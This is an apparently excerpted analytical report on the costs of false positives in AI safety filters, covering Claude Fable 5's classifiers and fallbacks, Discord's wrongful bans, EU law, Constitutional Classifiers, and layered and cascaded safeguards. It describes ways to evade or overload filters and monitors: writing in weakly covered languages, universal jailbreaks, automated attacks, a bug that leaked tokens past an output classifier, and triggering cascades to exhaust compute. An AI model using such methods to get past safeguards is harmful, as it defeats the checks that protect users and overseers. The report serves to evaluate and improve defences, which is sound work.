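average miss rate = s₁·m₁ + s₂·m₂ + … + sₙ·mₙ

Suppose 95% of a service's hateful texts are in English and 5% are in Arabic, and Qwen3Guard misses 8.6% of the English texts and 63.4% of the Arabic ones, as in the test. The average miss rate is 11.3%, which looks acceptable, but someone who deliberately writes in Arabic can expect the filter to miss 63.4% of their hateful texts. A language can therefore determine how well the filter resists an attacker even if it barely affects the average, provided that the model behind the filter understands that language.

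The dialect gaps in OpenAI's service are much smaller. It would catch about 300 of 1,000 harmful prompts in standard American English and 254 in Jamaican English. An attacker gains little by switching to Jamaican English when the filter already misses about 700 prompts in standard American English. Here, the weak detection in every variety matters more than the gap between them.

Reducing a filter's false positives can make it miss more harmful prompts. NSFW-T behaved as though its threshold were lower for African American English, so an operator could try to compensate by raising the threshold for that dialect. But the software would first have to detect the dialect, and anyone could then imitate it to get more lenient treatment. Retraining avoided this trade-off in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The classifier trained on equal shares of all six varieties flagged almost the same proportion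 of harmful prompts in each, and its false positive gap was zero.

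## What happens to people who are wrongly flagged?

The consequences of a false positive depend on what the operator does with the flag. A service can refuse the request, pass it to a weaker model, give a worse answer without saying so, ban the account or demand proof of identity. These outcomes differ greatly in how much they harm the person and how hard they are to notice or contest.

| Outcome | What the person sees | What the person can do |
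|---|---|---|
| Refusal | an error or stock message, sometimes with a category | reword the request, report the mistake |
| Fallback | a notice and an answer from a weaker model | edit the message, switch back, report the mistake |
| Hidden degradation | a worse answer with no notice | nothing, unless they find out |
| Account ban | no access to the account | appeal, if the operator offers it |
| Demand for verification | an application form and a request for documents | comply, or do without |

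People who used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for biology, security or AI research in 2026 could face any of the outcomes in the table except a ban. Wrongful bans have happened on Discord.

### Which topics set off the Fable 5 filters

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, which was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted and was available only to selected partners. Fable's classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8, along with suspected attempts at distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. Another safeguard, against building frontier AI models, was at first invisible to users.

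Anthropic deliberately set Fable to fall back for most biology and chemistry requests, whether or not they were dangerous. When the filter flagged a student's harmless biology question, that was a false positive, but the classifier was working as intended. Rewording was therefore unlikely to help as long as the question was still about biology.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the filters' later scope. In cybersecurity, they target offensive techniques such as building malware, but according to the page, people doing routine security work should also expect frequent fallbacks. In biology, they cover much of virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design. The filters also check files, search results and the assistant's memory, so a person can trigger a fallback with text they didn't write.

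An anonymous test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives an idea of how broad the biology filter was at launch. It put 120 multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, 15 from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a public collection of exam questions. Opus answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
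| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Claude Code, the program used for the test, returned an error stating that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. A pupil who got that message might reasonably have worried about her account.

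The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on the choice of subjects. With 15 questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance. But a filter that blocked only half of high-school biology questions would almost never block all 15, so the result fits Anthropic's description of a filter that caught most of the subject.

The security filter passed every exam question on computer security. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI, a company that runs benchmark tests, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its cybersecurity questions. The most likely explanation is that the filter reacts more to practical tasks than to textbook knowledge. If so, the refusals would mainly affect people who secure systems for a living, not students.

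### Why Anthropic accepted so many false positives

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the company's reasoning. Its tests indicated that Fable could give a malicious user significant help, unavailable elsewhere, towards a biological weapon. Harmful and beneficial work can also look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Capable attackers exploit this similarity by disguising their requests as ordinary research.

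Anthropic therefore had to choose between launching with almost all biology blocked and waiting for a more precise classifier. It estimated that waiting would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. The early launch clearly benefited programmers and lawyers, and it left biologists little worse off than a delay would have, since Opus 4.8 was already available and still answered most of the blocked questions.

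The argument is strong for requests that could contribute to mass deaths but weaker for a question about giraffes, whose answer would not help an attacker. Anthropic itself lost sales because of the delay, while its customers had to deal with the false positives. The company admitted at launch that the filters were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

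### What the published rates count

Two very different rates circulated after the launch, and they measure different things. The larger one, under 5%, is the average share of sessions in which any safeguard triggered. Anthropic based it on early data, so it may not apply to the much larger group of users who arrived later.

The smaller figure, about 0.03% of traffic, covers only the hidden safeguard against AI development. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes it from the original system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model. It is not Fable's overall rate because it leaves out biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where most of the complaints arose. Neither figure is strictly a false positive rate, since both count correct flags as well as mistakes.

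A rate per session also looks higher than a rate per request. If a session contains n requests and the filter flags each with probability q, independently of the others, then

share of sessions with a flag = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each session has 20 requests, flagging 0.26% of requests is enough to affect 5% of sessions. In practice, flags cluster within sessions because someone who asks one question about viruses usually asks another, so the same 5% of sessions could include many more flagged requests.

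An average over all users is also a poor measure of the effect on the people most affected. Anthropic expected the 0.03% of traffic affected by the hidden safeguard to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of their traffic. They are probably heavy users, so the true share would be lower, but still far above 0.03%.

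### How much a fallback costs compared with a refusal

In Anthropic's apps, when a flagged request falls back to Opus, the user sees a notice and a label showing which model answered. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Anthropic recommends editing the flagged message before switching, because it remains in the conversation and can trigger the filter again. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flag pauses the conversation.

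Developers who call Fable from their own programs get a refusal when a request is flagged, unless they have set up a fallback, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic also distinguishes classifier blocks from the model's own refusals, so developers can tell whether a classifier blocked a request and, if so, which one.

Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The results show how much the treatment of blocked questions affects the score.

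| Test | With fallback | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Fable fell from second to 94th in the science test ranking, though the overall index barely changed. The gap of almost 38 points on the science test means Opus correctly answered at least that share of the questions in Fable's place. A scientist with questions like these would lose a lot from a refusal but little from a fallback to Opus.

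Falling back to a weaker model hurts performance more on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work by agents, the filters intervened in about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over. The two sets contained different tasks, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. But Opus 4.8 working alone passed only 15.8% of the tasks Fable had handled alone, which suggests that losing the stronger model lowers the pass rate.

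These results also created a problem for independent testing. Artificial Analysis, another benchmarking company, counted the fallback answers in its Intelligence Index, where Opus took over on roughly 8% of tasks. Its score reflects the service a customer gets but mixes two models. A score that excluded the blocked tasks would measure Fable alone, but only on subjects the filters allow. Anthropic can also retune the classifiers at any time, which can make an old score outdated even if the model stays the same.

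A person who thinks a flag was wrong can report it through "Send feedback". Anthropic says these reports help it narrow the filters, but its help page includes no promise to decide individual cases or reply, so the process falls short of an appeal.

A wrong flag can also cost money. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model has written anything, so a biologist whose harmless question is blocked this way pays on the same terms as an attacker. The charge is meant to make coordinated attacks on the filters more expensive. Requests blocked at that stage in other categories are free. Anthropic says it charges in the three categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but its page doesn't give the rates.

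### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Under the original safeguard against AI development, Fable was meant to still answer requests for help building frontier language models, but less well and without telling the person who asked. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by altering the prompt, by shifting the model's internal activations as it ran (steering vectors), or by applying a small set of extra trained weights.

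Anthropic feared that Fable would speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the company argued that a technical barrier would stop the people most willing to break them.

Critics found the passage in the 319-page system card within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House technology policy adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was a pretext for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, which would concentrate power. Goldman notes that safety experts who usually side with Anthropic joined the protest.

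Anthropic backed down on 10 June, a day after the launch. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation for originally making the safeguard invisible. The company said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, which let Anthropic launch quickly with "very few false positives". The concern about probing is reasonable, since outsiders can learn a filter's rules from its decisions. When Anthropic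 made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Hiding that an answer had been deliberately weakened was still the worse choice for anyone wrongly flagged. A researcher who doesn't know her answer was weakened may spend days looking for a fault in her own code, or drop an idea that would have worked. Users also can't report mistakes they don't know about, so Anthropic would have missed complaints it could have used to test its claim of very few false positives.

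The restriction itself remains and covers a narrow set of tasks, such as the infrastructure for training a model across many machines and the design of AI chips. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the category.

### What the August revision changed

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier.

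Most of the benefit went to doctors and nurses and to people with everyday questions, such as those about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. Professional researchers gained much less. Anthropic still blocks work it considers dual-use (useful for both good and harm), and it advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development. Flagged biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, so users lose less from a fallback than they did in June.

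Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones and how much came from being more lenient.

The 85% figure can't settle this either, because harmful requests are rare, as in the earlier base-rate example. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 biology fallbacks a week, 10 of them for harmful requests, and the new one causes 1,500. The reduction is 85% whether those 1,500 include all 10 harmful requests or none.

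Three months later, filters of this kind were standard in Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says many biology and cybersecurity queries are still automatically routed to less capable models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* says Opus 5 similarly falls back to Opus 4.8 for some cybersecurity queries, though less often than Fable 5 did.

### Who can prove that their work is legitimate

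Anthropic's main answer for professionals whose work the filters block is verification, in which the operator checks who someone is and what they do, then relaxes some safeguards for them. Very few people had this option at the June launch. Cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, a programme run with the US government. A small number of life scientists were to get Fable without its biology and chemistry filters, but with the cybersecurity filter still on.

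By November, people could apply to two Anthropic programmes. The Cyber Verification Program is for legitimate defensive security work. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in that field access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer complains about what happened when he asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he works on. It found a flaw that one line of code could fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He writes that to get an exemption through the cybersecurity programme, he would have had to wait several business days, submit an ID or passport, and give up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval.

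He used a freely available Chinese model, GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw and helped him fix it. His post is one angry account and doesn't name the Claude model involved. But it illustrates a weakness of filtering by topic, because finding a flaw, proving it can be exploited and fixing it all involve the same information. He also points out that criminals can use models without safeguards. This argument is strongest for simple tasks like his. For attacks that only the strongest models can carry out, a weaker model without safeguards is a poor substitute, so the filter may still deter people.

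Applicants who hand over identity documents risk having them exposed, as Discord users' ID photos were in a break-in. Having to give up data-retention exemptions is another obstacle for firms that promised their clients confidentiality. A large company can assign a lawyer to the application and wait a week for an answer, but a two-person firm with an open security hole may not be able to.

Anthropic says the programmes are for teams, organisations and professionals. A biology teacher, a student, a hobbyist or a patient with a question about toxicology has no obvious way to qualify. These people need a more accurate classifier more than they need a verification programme, and the August revision probably helped them more than any application could have.

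OpenAI introduced a comparable scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Freelancers can join this more easily than a scheme built around organisations, but it excludes people who can't or won't provide identification.

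When a classifier wrongly flags someone, the operator ought to correct the error. A verification programme shifts that burden to the flagged person, who must prove that they are trustworthy, at their own expense and sometimes before they can finish an urgent repair.

### Discord's wrongful bans

Someone who is banned can lose their messages, contacts and communities as well as an answer. In July 2026, Discord admitted that it had wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts over harmless images. donn's *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts* reproduces the company's explanation. Discord made about 8,200 of the bans between May and the week before the announcement, and another 200 in a single weekend.

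Discord compares uploads with known harmful material and flags those that look similar. This catches cropped or compressed copies, but the software can also match unrelated pictures. Users reported being banned for posting images of chessboards, game textures and Minecraft inventories, all of which contain grids. But only about 200 bans involved grid-like images, while about 8,000 involved other harmless pictures, Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, said, according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*.

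Under Discord's procedure, a flag should have paused the person's uploads until an employee had looked at the image, but a bug banned the account instead. Employees reviewed the images and correctly cleared the accounts, but the same bug kept the bans in place. Routinely comparing cleared accounts with those still banned could have exposed the fault in May.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) dates Discord's acknowledgement to 7 July, so the first people banned may have been locked out for about two months. Discord says it has restored every affected account, but Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* mentions a note by users of the social network X that disputes this. The article also says Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, which means about one in 24,000 was banned. A fault that rare is easy to miss in a company's overall statistics, so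 individual complaints may be the only early sign of it.

Complaints work only if someone reads them. In the discussion below donn's post, another user says Discord restricted his account for a year for "spamming" after he tried to join a server, then automatically rejected his appeal. Nobody can verify his claim. If it is true, the appeal process repeated the automated decision without checking it.

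### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users some protection against decisions like these. Under Article 17, a hosting service, which stores information at a user's request, must give the user specific reasons when it removes or demotes content, or suspends an account, because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. It must state the facts and the rule it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how the user can challenge the decision.

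Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, have further duties unless they are small companies. Under Article 20, they must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and they can't decide those complaints by automated means alone. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified independent body. Discord's open communities seem to bring it under these rules, so a wrongly banned user in the EU should have been able to get a human decision on a complaint. Platforms must also reverse a wrong decision without undue delay, but Discord's bug prevented this even after employees had cleared the accounts.

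AI assistants fit these categories badly. A private conversation with Claude or ChatGPT isn't public, so Article 20 gives no right of complaint over an ordinary refusal or fallback. It is less clear whether saved conversations make an assistant a hosting service. If they do, the provider would probably have to give reasons for banning an account, but a single refused answer probably wouldn't count as suspending part of the service.

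EU data protection law covers a few of the remaining cases. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When the law allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Having a question about giraffes sent to Opus is far too minor for Article 22 to apply, but losing an account needed for work might be serious enough.

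Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but only for significant decisions based on certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness. An ordinary chatbot safety filter isn't one of these systems.

The gap is widest when a company weakens a model's answers without telling users. Article 17 requires a social network to tell users when it demotes their posts for breaking the rules. No equally clear provision would have required Anthropic to tell Fable's users that it had weakened an answer. The company changed its policy because customers and researchers read the system card and protested.

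## How can these weaknesses be reduced, and what does each remedy cost?

Removing a moderation layer would end its false positives but leave the model's own training as the only protection. The best evidence that filters add protection beyond that training comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result because it sells the models the filters protect.

### What the filters prevent

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics, and a language model generates training examples from it. One classifier then checks each request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it. The filters mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get detailed answers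 to most of the forbidden questions in a field.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a technique that worked on ten test questions. About 183 actively participated, for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. No technique they reported produced answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But the prototype was far too strict to use because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

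A retrained version, limited to chemical weapons, reduced the success rate of machine-generated attacks from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19, and required 23.7% more computation. This low refusal rate was not measured on the prototype, which people had tested for thousands of hours. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, it wrongly flagged about 1.74% of traffic.

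Those figures are now out of date. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, developed at Anthropic, that reads the request and the answer together. It also uses a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations while the model writes. The table compares four designs. A "serious failure" is an attack that got more than five of eight test questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

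| Design | Computing cost | Serious failures | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is convincing. If the previous generation added 23.7%, the final design would add about 0.8%, which is consistent with the roughly 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The same page reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that compares the final design's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Compared with the previous generation in the table, the drop is 32%. The last step cut computation eightfold but raised refusals from 360 to 500 per million requests. Some of those refusals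 were presumably correct, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of traffic wrongly refused.

The evidence for better protection is weaker, because one failure is too few to measure a rate. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, and there would be one or none about 12% of the time. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak, but *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers.

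A filter that stops most attacks and refuses one request in 2,000 is well worth having against weapons of mass destruction. The case for such a filter is weaker where the harmful messages it misses would do less damage. The one-in-2,000 rate is also an average, and the 2025 classifiers refused harmless questions from chemists more often than those from other people.

### What each extra layer adds

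An operator who distrusts one filter can add more and let any of them block a request. If each of n filters wrongly flags a share f of harmless requests, independently of the others, then together they flag

combined false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Four filters that each flag 1% would together flag 3.9%. If each also missed 20% of harmful requests, all four would miss only 0.16%.

Both results depend on the filters making errors independently. If the four filters always made the same mistakes, they would together flag 1% of harmless requests and miss 20% of harmful ones, the same as a single filter. When errors overlap, extra filters wrongly flag fewer additional harmless requests but also catch fewer additional harmful ones. Ideally, an operator would combine filters that miss different harmful requests but wrongly flag the same few harmless ones.

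Filters that share training data tend to share its gaps. If the data has no examples of a certain kind of fraud, every filter trained on it may miss that fraud. Filters built on the same base model can also share its weaknesses. Some harmful requests are hard to recognise, so even unrelated filters can miss the same ones.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks miss the same actions, using 560 agent actions that ought to be blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5%. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A list of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4% by itself but 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected with independent errors.

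To compare such combinations, Yang calculates how many independent filters would give the same result. With P for the share of harmful actions that every filter misses and g for the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, that number is

equivalent filters = ln P / ln g

The two judges were equivalent to about 1.3 independent filters, and the rules plus one judge were equivalent to about 2.1. Using a second judge from another company didn't help much. A DeepSeek judge overlapped with judges from Anthropic and OpenAI about as much as Anthropic's judges overlapped with one another. Rules fail for different reasons than judges do, because they match text without interpreting it.

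Yang also added either the rules or a fourth judge to every combination of three judges. In total, the rules caught 86 actions that the three judges had missed, and the fourth judge caught 22. These totals treat actions that a filter sent to a human as missed. If those referrals count as catches, the rules caught 31 and the fourth judge caught 21.

These results overstate how well the rules would work in many real systems, because the project that wrote the rules also built the test actions and had added rules after some of those actions slipped through. The rules missed 53% of 87 harmful actions involving cloud services and similar systems, which they weren't written to cover. The study also included no attempts at evasion, and anyone who knows a fixed rule can write a command that avoids it. A rule list takes little compute and can serve as a second layer against known dangerous commands,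 but it can't replace a judge.

Layering safeguards can also produce far more false positives than the arithmetic implies. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. They tested the system with optimised attacks on 100 harmful requests and with 100 harmless requests.

| Safeguards in use | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
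|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model only | 3% | 26% |
| The six others | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Adding six safeguards to the guard model more than tripled refusals, while the attack success rate fell from 3% to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An operator would do better to keep only the guard model, unless another kind of attack defeats it. A second attack method succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, so a backup could still be useful, but it would have to be better than these six.

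Of the 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard tested alone, but the assembled system refused 83. The other 23 were refused only when the safeguards were combined, so testing each one separately would have missed them. This happened because two of the safeguards change the text or instructions the model receives, and those changes interact. The rates are high partly because the harmless requests were designed to resemble harmful ones. Commercial filters refuse a far smaller share of ordinary traffic, but the interaction between layers is a reason to test any system as a whole.

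The study also found that a threshold set on one kind of text may not suit another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one probe's threshold to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. Adding that probe raised refusals of the harmless test requests from 8% to 26%.

### What a cascade saves

A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and sends only the doubtful cases to an expensive one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, traces the idea to software from 2001 that looked for objects in photographs and used a cheap first step to discard most of the image. With c₁ and c₂ for the costs of the two checks and e for the share of requests that the first one passes on,

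cost per request = c₁ + e·c₂

In Cunningham and colleagues' two-classifier design, the first check uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes about 10% of traffic on to it. Average compute is therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what running the second check on everything would use. In the final design, the probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055.

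A cascade can also reduce false positives, because both checks usually have to object before the system blocks anything. In the layered arrangement above, one objection is enough. The price is more missed harm, as with the second stage of Claude Code's auto mode. If the first check misses a share m₁ of harmful requests and the second misses a share m₂ of those it receives, the whole cascade misses

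miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁)·m₂

A second check therefore cannot catch harmful texts that a biased first check misses. Qwen3Guard missed 63.4% of the hateful Arabic texts in the test described earlier. If an operator used it as the first check at the same threshold, at least that share of such texts would get through, even with a perfect second check.

Bias in the other direction does less harm when the second check alone decides. Speakers of an over-flagged dialect would wait slightly longer, and the second check could clear them. But in Anthropic's final design, the second check doesn't decide alone. With z for a classifier's raw score, the system combines the two as

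final score = 0.55·z(probe) + 0.45·z(classifier)

The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the ordinary classifiers did, so some of that bias probably carries over into the final decision. But the probe and the classifier made less similar errors than two classifiers did, and averaging them let fewer attacks through than using either one alone.

An attacker could also trigger the first check on purpose to use up the operator's computing capacity. If planted text sent an extra tenth of traffic to the second check in the final design, the share of traffic reaching that check would rise from 5.5% to about 15%, and the system would use 2.7 times as much computation. If the attacker could trigger the first check on every request, it would use 18 times as much, compared with about three times in the two-classifier design. The more computation a cascade normally saves, the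 less prepared its operator may be for a surge. Keeping spare capacity for the second check reduces that danger but also reduces the saving.

It is uncertain how easily an attacker could trigger the filter deliberately. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its output. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results are less reassuring, since their activation probe blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of those optimised to evade it. However, their probe was simpler than Anthropic's and guarded a much weaker model. Both teams studied attempts to evade the filter, not to trigger it.

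### A release test for the whole layer

Wang and colleagues propose judging a filter by the attacks it stops, the delay and memory it adds, and its false positive rate. They note that evaluations often focus on the attacks and overlook the rest. These measures are a good start, but average delay and average false positives don't capture deliberate abuse or unequal treatment, so a fuller test before release would include four more checks.

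| Check | Who has tried it | What developers publish, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately triggered false positives | academic teams, on guard models for text and images | refusal rates on ordinary traffic |
| Worst-case running time | the academic team that stalled agents' guards | average computing cost |
| Error rates by group and language | outside auditors, some guard model developers | OpenAI's detection rates by race for its CSAM classifier |
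| Behaviour when the filter fails | the same stalling study, for time-outs | Microsoft's and OpenAI's notes on missing verdicts |

For the first check, testers would try to get harmless requests blocked by changing only what an outsider could reach, such as a web page, a shared template or a picture. They would report the share of requests blocked and the access they needed. Anthropic's bounty programme for the prototype paid testers a total of $95,000 for obtaining harmful answers. A company could run a similar programme that paid for reliable ways to get other users' harmless requests blocked. The collected triggers would be sensitive, but they could also be used for retraining.

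Running time needs to be tested separately because an attack can have little effect on the average. If one check in a thousand takes 148 times as long as usual, the average rises by only 15%. A useful report would include the running times of the slowest checks on planted text, measured with the token limit that the operator will use in service, and the number of checks that reached that limit without a verdict.

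Error rates by group and language require a lot of text when the rates are low. A tester who finds no false positives in N harmless texts can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

3 / N

To show that a filter wrongly flags less than 0.1% of harmless texts in one language, a tester needs about 3,000 such texts, none of them flagged. Eleven languages would require 33,000, preferably written or checked by native speakers. Operators can test matched texts, as studies of dialect have done, instead of collecting their users' ethnicity. If they find a gap, one possible repair is to retrain the filter on balanced data and test it again on the same texts. Testers also need to measure how many harmful texts the filter misses for each group, as the Hindi results showed.

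Testing what happens when a filter fails is probably the cheapest of the four remedies. Engineers can disconnect the filter, overload it or make it return a corrupted verdict, then check whether content gets through, what the user sees and whether the monitoring software detects the failure. Even carefully built systems have such faults. During Anthropic's bounty programme, one tester's apparent universal jailbreak was caused by a programming error that let the service send up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues concluded that testers should attack the deployed system as well as the classifier.

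If a system refers uncertain cases to people, tests of it have to include those people's decisions. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human. Its miss rate would be 1.4% if the reviewer stopped all 47 and 9.8% if the reviewer stopped none. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, people stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. At that rate, the judge's miss rate would be about 8.7%, so the 1.4% figure would be badly misleading.

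Operators also need to repeat the tests when anything changes, including the way software calls the model. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one set of judgements, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. For 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had replied. In another comparison, Claude Sonnet flagged 6 of 379 harmless actions under one set of conditions and 76 under another, although Yang's records list the same version for both. A test result is valid only for the model, instructions and settings that produced it, so an operator should record all three with every verdict.

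### What to publish and what to keep private

Publishing a filter's details helps outsiders find its mistakes, but attackers can read those details too. Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details of their method to protect the system. They still published a sample constitution for chemical weapons and described the system's structure to the people they paid to attack it. Cunningham and colleagues even give the weights that combine the two scores. Anthropic evidently considers the general design safe to share.

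A filter's weights are the most important details to keep private. Doing so makes false-positive triggers harder to develop, though it does little against text that stalls a guard model. Secrecy about a filter's use also harms the people it flags, because they can't contest a decision if they don't know that a filter made it.

Publishing a filter's false positive rates, slowest running times and failure behaviour helps customers a great deal and gives attackers fairly little. Developers who build on the service need to know if it fails open so that they can protect their own users. An attacker could exploit that behaviour, but can often discover it anyway by overloading the filter. If a company thinks disclosing it is too risky, it would do better to change the behaviour.

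Publishing the rate of missed harm for each language is a harder case. If a table showed that a filter catches 91% of hateful texts in English and 37% in Arabic, attackers would know which language to use. Arabic speakers would also learn that the service protects them badly, and without that information they have little chance of getting the fault corrected. A reasonable compromise is to give independent auditors the full results at once and publish them after a fixed period for repairs. Without a deadline, a company could keep an embarrassing gap secret indefinitely.

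Auditors also need the miss rate to judge a claimed improvement, such as the drop in fallbacks after Anthropic revised its biology classifier. By testing a classifier on a private set of harmful and harmless requests, they could check whether it had become more accurate or just more lenient, without publishing the requests.
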